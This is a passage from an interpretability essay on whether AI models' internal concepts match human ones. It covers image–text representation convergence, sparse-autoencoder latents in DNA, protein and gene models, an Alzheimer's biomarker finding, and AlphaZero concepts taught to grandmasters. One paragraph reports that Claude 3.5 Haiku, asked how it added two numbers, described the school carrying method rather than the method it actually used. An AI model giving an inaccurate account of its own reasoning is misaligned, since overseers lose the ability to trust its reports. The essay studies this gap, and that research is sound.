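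Missing detail in the captions explains only part of this. Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write longer captions for ImageNet photographs, but agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. When they compared the full ranking of distances, a vision model and a language model agreed only 51% to 58% as well as two vision models did. Within single ImageNet categories, the figure was 77% to 85%, so the models disagree about more than fine distinctions between similar things. Among the newer language models they tested, better scores on reasoning tests no longer went with closer agreement with vision models.

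Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree because they measure different things. The ten nearest neighbours are much closer in a collection of 15 million than in one of 1,024, so at least part of the fall reflects a stricter test. They also found a problem with calibrating the best match over all layers, which changed the trend of CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in one family of language models. When they compared fixed layers, the trend kept its sign after calibration. Global convergence therefore remains an open question.

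*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) takes a third position, that relationships between items converge across the whole collection as well as locally. Part of the evidence for convergence across the collection is agreement between trees that join all the items with the shortest total distance. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by two such trees joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so comparing trees adds little evidence beyond neighbour overlap.

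All these results are compatible with image and text models agreeing on broad categories. Such agreement is weak evidence that the categories exist in nature, because the pictures and the text both come largely from the internet and can reflect the same human conventions. For example, a fish fork can appear beside a salad fork in photographs as well as in etiquette guides. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that independently trained models share structure, but rejects the claim that they are converging on an underlying reality.

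### Latents in models of DNA and proteins

DNA is a better test because nobody wrote it. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of DNA, from a curated collection of genomes. Researchers trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on one layer of the model's 7-billion-parameter version. One latent is associated with prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. ScienceBlog reports that others match the boundaries between exons and introns, where cells cut the introns out of their copy of a gene.

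Cells cut at these boundaries whether or not anyone has named them, and a prophage has a different origin from the DNA around it. These are good candidates for divisions that exist in nature, and Evo 2 could not have learned them from biology textbooks. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can form recognisable concepts without human text.

The match is imperfect, though. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, includes an independent test of the prophage latent. The latent was active in the right regions of some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing, was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations.

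Researchers find latents like these by comparing them with annotations, which record what biologists already know about a sequence. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025), a study of the DNA model HyenaDNA, counted a latent as active above 0.15 and checked how well its active positions matched known protein-binding sites on chromosome 14. A latent for a real but undiscovered element would fail this test, as would a latent that responds to noise. The method therefore selects for legibility, much as a probe does.

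The share of latents with a description also depends heavily on the method:

- *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) covers Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Of its 82,525 working latents, 52.4% had a statistically significant match in at least one of five biological databases.
- *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a protein model whose SAE has 16,384 latents. AI agents using GPT-5 gave every one of them a biological description.

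The two figures come from different models and are not directly comparable, but it is unlikely that proteins are perfectly legible and gene activity only half so. A language model asked for a description will usually produce one, while a database search can fail to return a match. The 52.4% could be too high, because one match in any of five databases is a lenient standard, or too low, because the other 47.6% may include real biology that the databases don't cover.

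In a dictionary as large as Evo 2's, a few latents may also resemble an annotation by chance. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) used the same data to select latents and to display them, and it rightly calls the results candidate associations that still need independent validation.

### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

In 2026 Goodfire used a model's latents to look for something biologists did not already know. Its paper *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* concerns Pleiades, a model trained on human DNA and methylation (chemical marks that help control which genes are active). The model's developer, Prima Mente, had used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. Goodfire found that nine SAE latents accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and that all nine correlated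 strongly with fragment length. Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation but not to fragment length.

The team then built a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths. They kept 11 of 2,478 candidate measurements that were consistently useful in data from 81 people, and tested the classifier on 25 people from another study. Its score, the chance that it ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, was 0.78. Similar classifiers based on methylation or on the cells the DNA came from scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing. But 25 people are too few to be sure whether fragment length is better than methylation, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation). Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how researchers collected the data rather than the disease.

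If the result holds up, people will have learned a new fact from the model using an old concept. The length of a piece of DNA is easy to understand and biologists could already measure it, so researchers could recognise what the nine latents had in common and build a simpler classifier. If the latents had tracked a property with no name and no known way to measure it, researchers would have had trouble turning them into a finding with this method.

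### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a chess system from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between the system's representations and human chess concepts. Imitation can't explain these correspondences, so they probably arise because the concepts are useful for winning at chess. But the comparison began with concepts people already had.

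Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lack. AlphaZero evaluates many continuations before it moves. For a given position, the team took the continuation it preferred and some that it rejected, and searched for a sparse direction along which the activations for the preferred one scored higher. They treated this direction as a candidate for the concept behind the preferred continuation.

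They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

- **Teachability.** An earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves had to learn from examples of the concept and do better on new ones. This step removed 97.6% of candidates.
- **Novelty.** The direction had to be easier to rebuild from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

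Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. They chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and in 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

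In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to provoke a pawn move that slightly weakened Black's position, and then brought it back to the same square. In one continuation, that weakness allows White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the weakness, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, but solved two of four new ones after studying the solutions.

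This is encouraging evidence that people can learn concepts a machine found first, but it comes from four exceptional players. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying the solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. Giving some grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to rule this out, and the team used that comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero. We also can't infer much about the average AlphaZero concept from this result, because the filters removed concepts that even a similar network couldn't learn from examples.

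It is also unclear whether the concepts became legible. Schut and colleagues found them hard to name without oversimplifying, and describe one only roughly, as piece manoeuvres that span the board. A grandmaster who can find the right move but can't explain the idea has learned something, though not a description others could use to predict when the representation is active. Other concepts may be harder even to learn. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the study, describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed its move in a new puzzle on the same concept afterwards. AlphaZero had prioritised space and active pieces over winning back material.

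### Alien or not yet understood

The best-known evidence of useful features that people don't recognise comes from image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues changed photographs very slightly so that a classifier mistook, say, a dog for a cat, then labelled each photograph with the classifier's wrong answer. To a person, the collection looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. But a new classifier trained on it did far better than chance on normal, correctly labelled photographs. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs, although people can't see them.

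These patterns are part of the world, or at least of photographs of it, so learning from the world doesn't guarantee legible features. Human senses are also limited, so a pattern that people can't see in a photograph might still have a simple description, in terms of textures or frequencies, that nobody has worked out.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of addition was also unfamiliar, though less so. Lindsey and colleagues traced how it adds 36 and 59. One group of latents estimates the rough size of the answer, while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. If the estimate puts the answer between 88 and 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

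The school method is common in human writing, so the model could easily learn to describe it. The model developed its own method because it had to produce correct answers. A model can therefore learn a human explanation from human text without learning the human procedure. But anyone can follow the model's procedure once someone has explained it, and the same is true of the Fourier transform method that a small network used for clock arithmetic.

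Researchers would need evidence that people can't understand a representation even after serious study before calling it alien in a sense that would support pessimism about legibility. Failure to label it quickly shows only that nobody understands it yet. This matters for estimates of how much of a model is legible, because unlabelled latents may include undiscovered biology, patterns that need a new word, and noise. Even so, an auditor with a week to examine a model can't rely on a description that might take ten years to find.

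### Human and model categories

Researchers can also compare a model's categories with people's directly. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) searched the Pythia language models for "expert neurons", whose activity distinguishes sentences about a concept from other sentences. They measured how similar two concepts are in a model by dividing the number of expert neurons the concepts share by the number that are expert in at least one of them. If "cat" has 300 expert neurons, "dog" has 200 and they share 100, the similarity is 100/400, or 0.25.

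In the largest model, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.79 with human similarity ratings across 1,000 word pairs. Agreement between people was 0.84. The usual method, which compares the model's vectors for single words, reached at most 0.25, so a poor match with human ratings can result from the method.

The neurons also reflected human hierarchies. Of the neurons that were expert in all of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% were also expert in "animal", compared with less than 10% in two controls. For sports, the figure was 76%. Some of this overlap may come from the test sentences, since a passage about animals is likely to mention dogs or cats.

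*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found that language models form broad categories much like people's but capture finer distinctions poorly, such as how typical an item is of its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and a model can classify both as birds without reflecting this difference. The researchers suggest that models compress information more aggressively, while people keep detail that is useful in context. They caution that their measures don't capture every aspect of human abstraction, so models may make some of these distinctions in a form the measures miss.

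These language models learned from human text, so the matches can't show whether their categories came from the world or from us. The mismatches are more informative because they suggest that training on even a vast amount of human writing doesn't teach a model every distinction people make. For example, a model might separate honest from dishonest statements as people do, yet fail to distinguish a lie from a true statement chosen to mislead. A test that used only clear cases of honesty and dishonesty would miss that failure.
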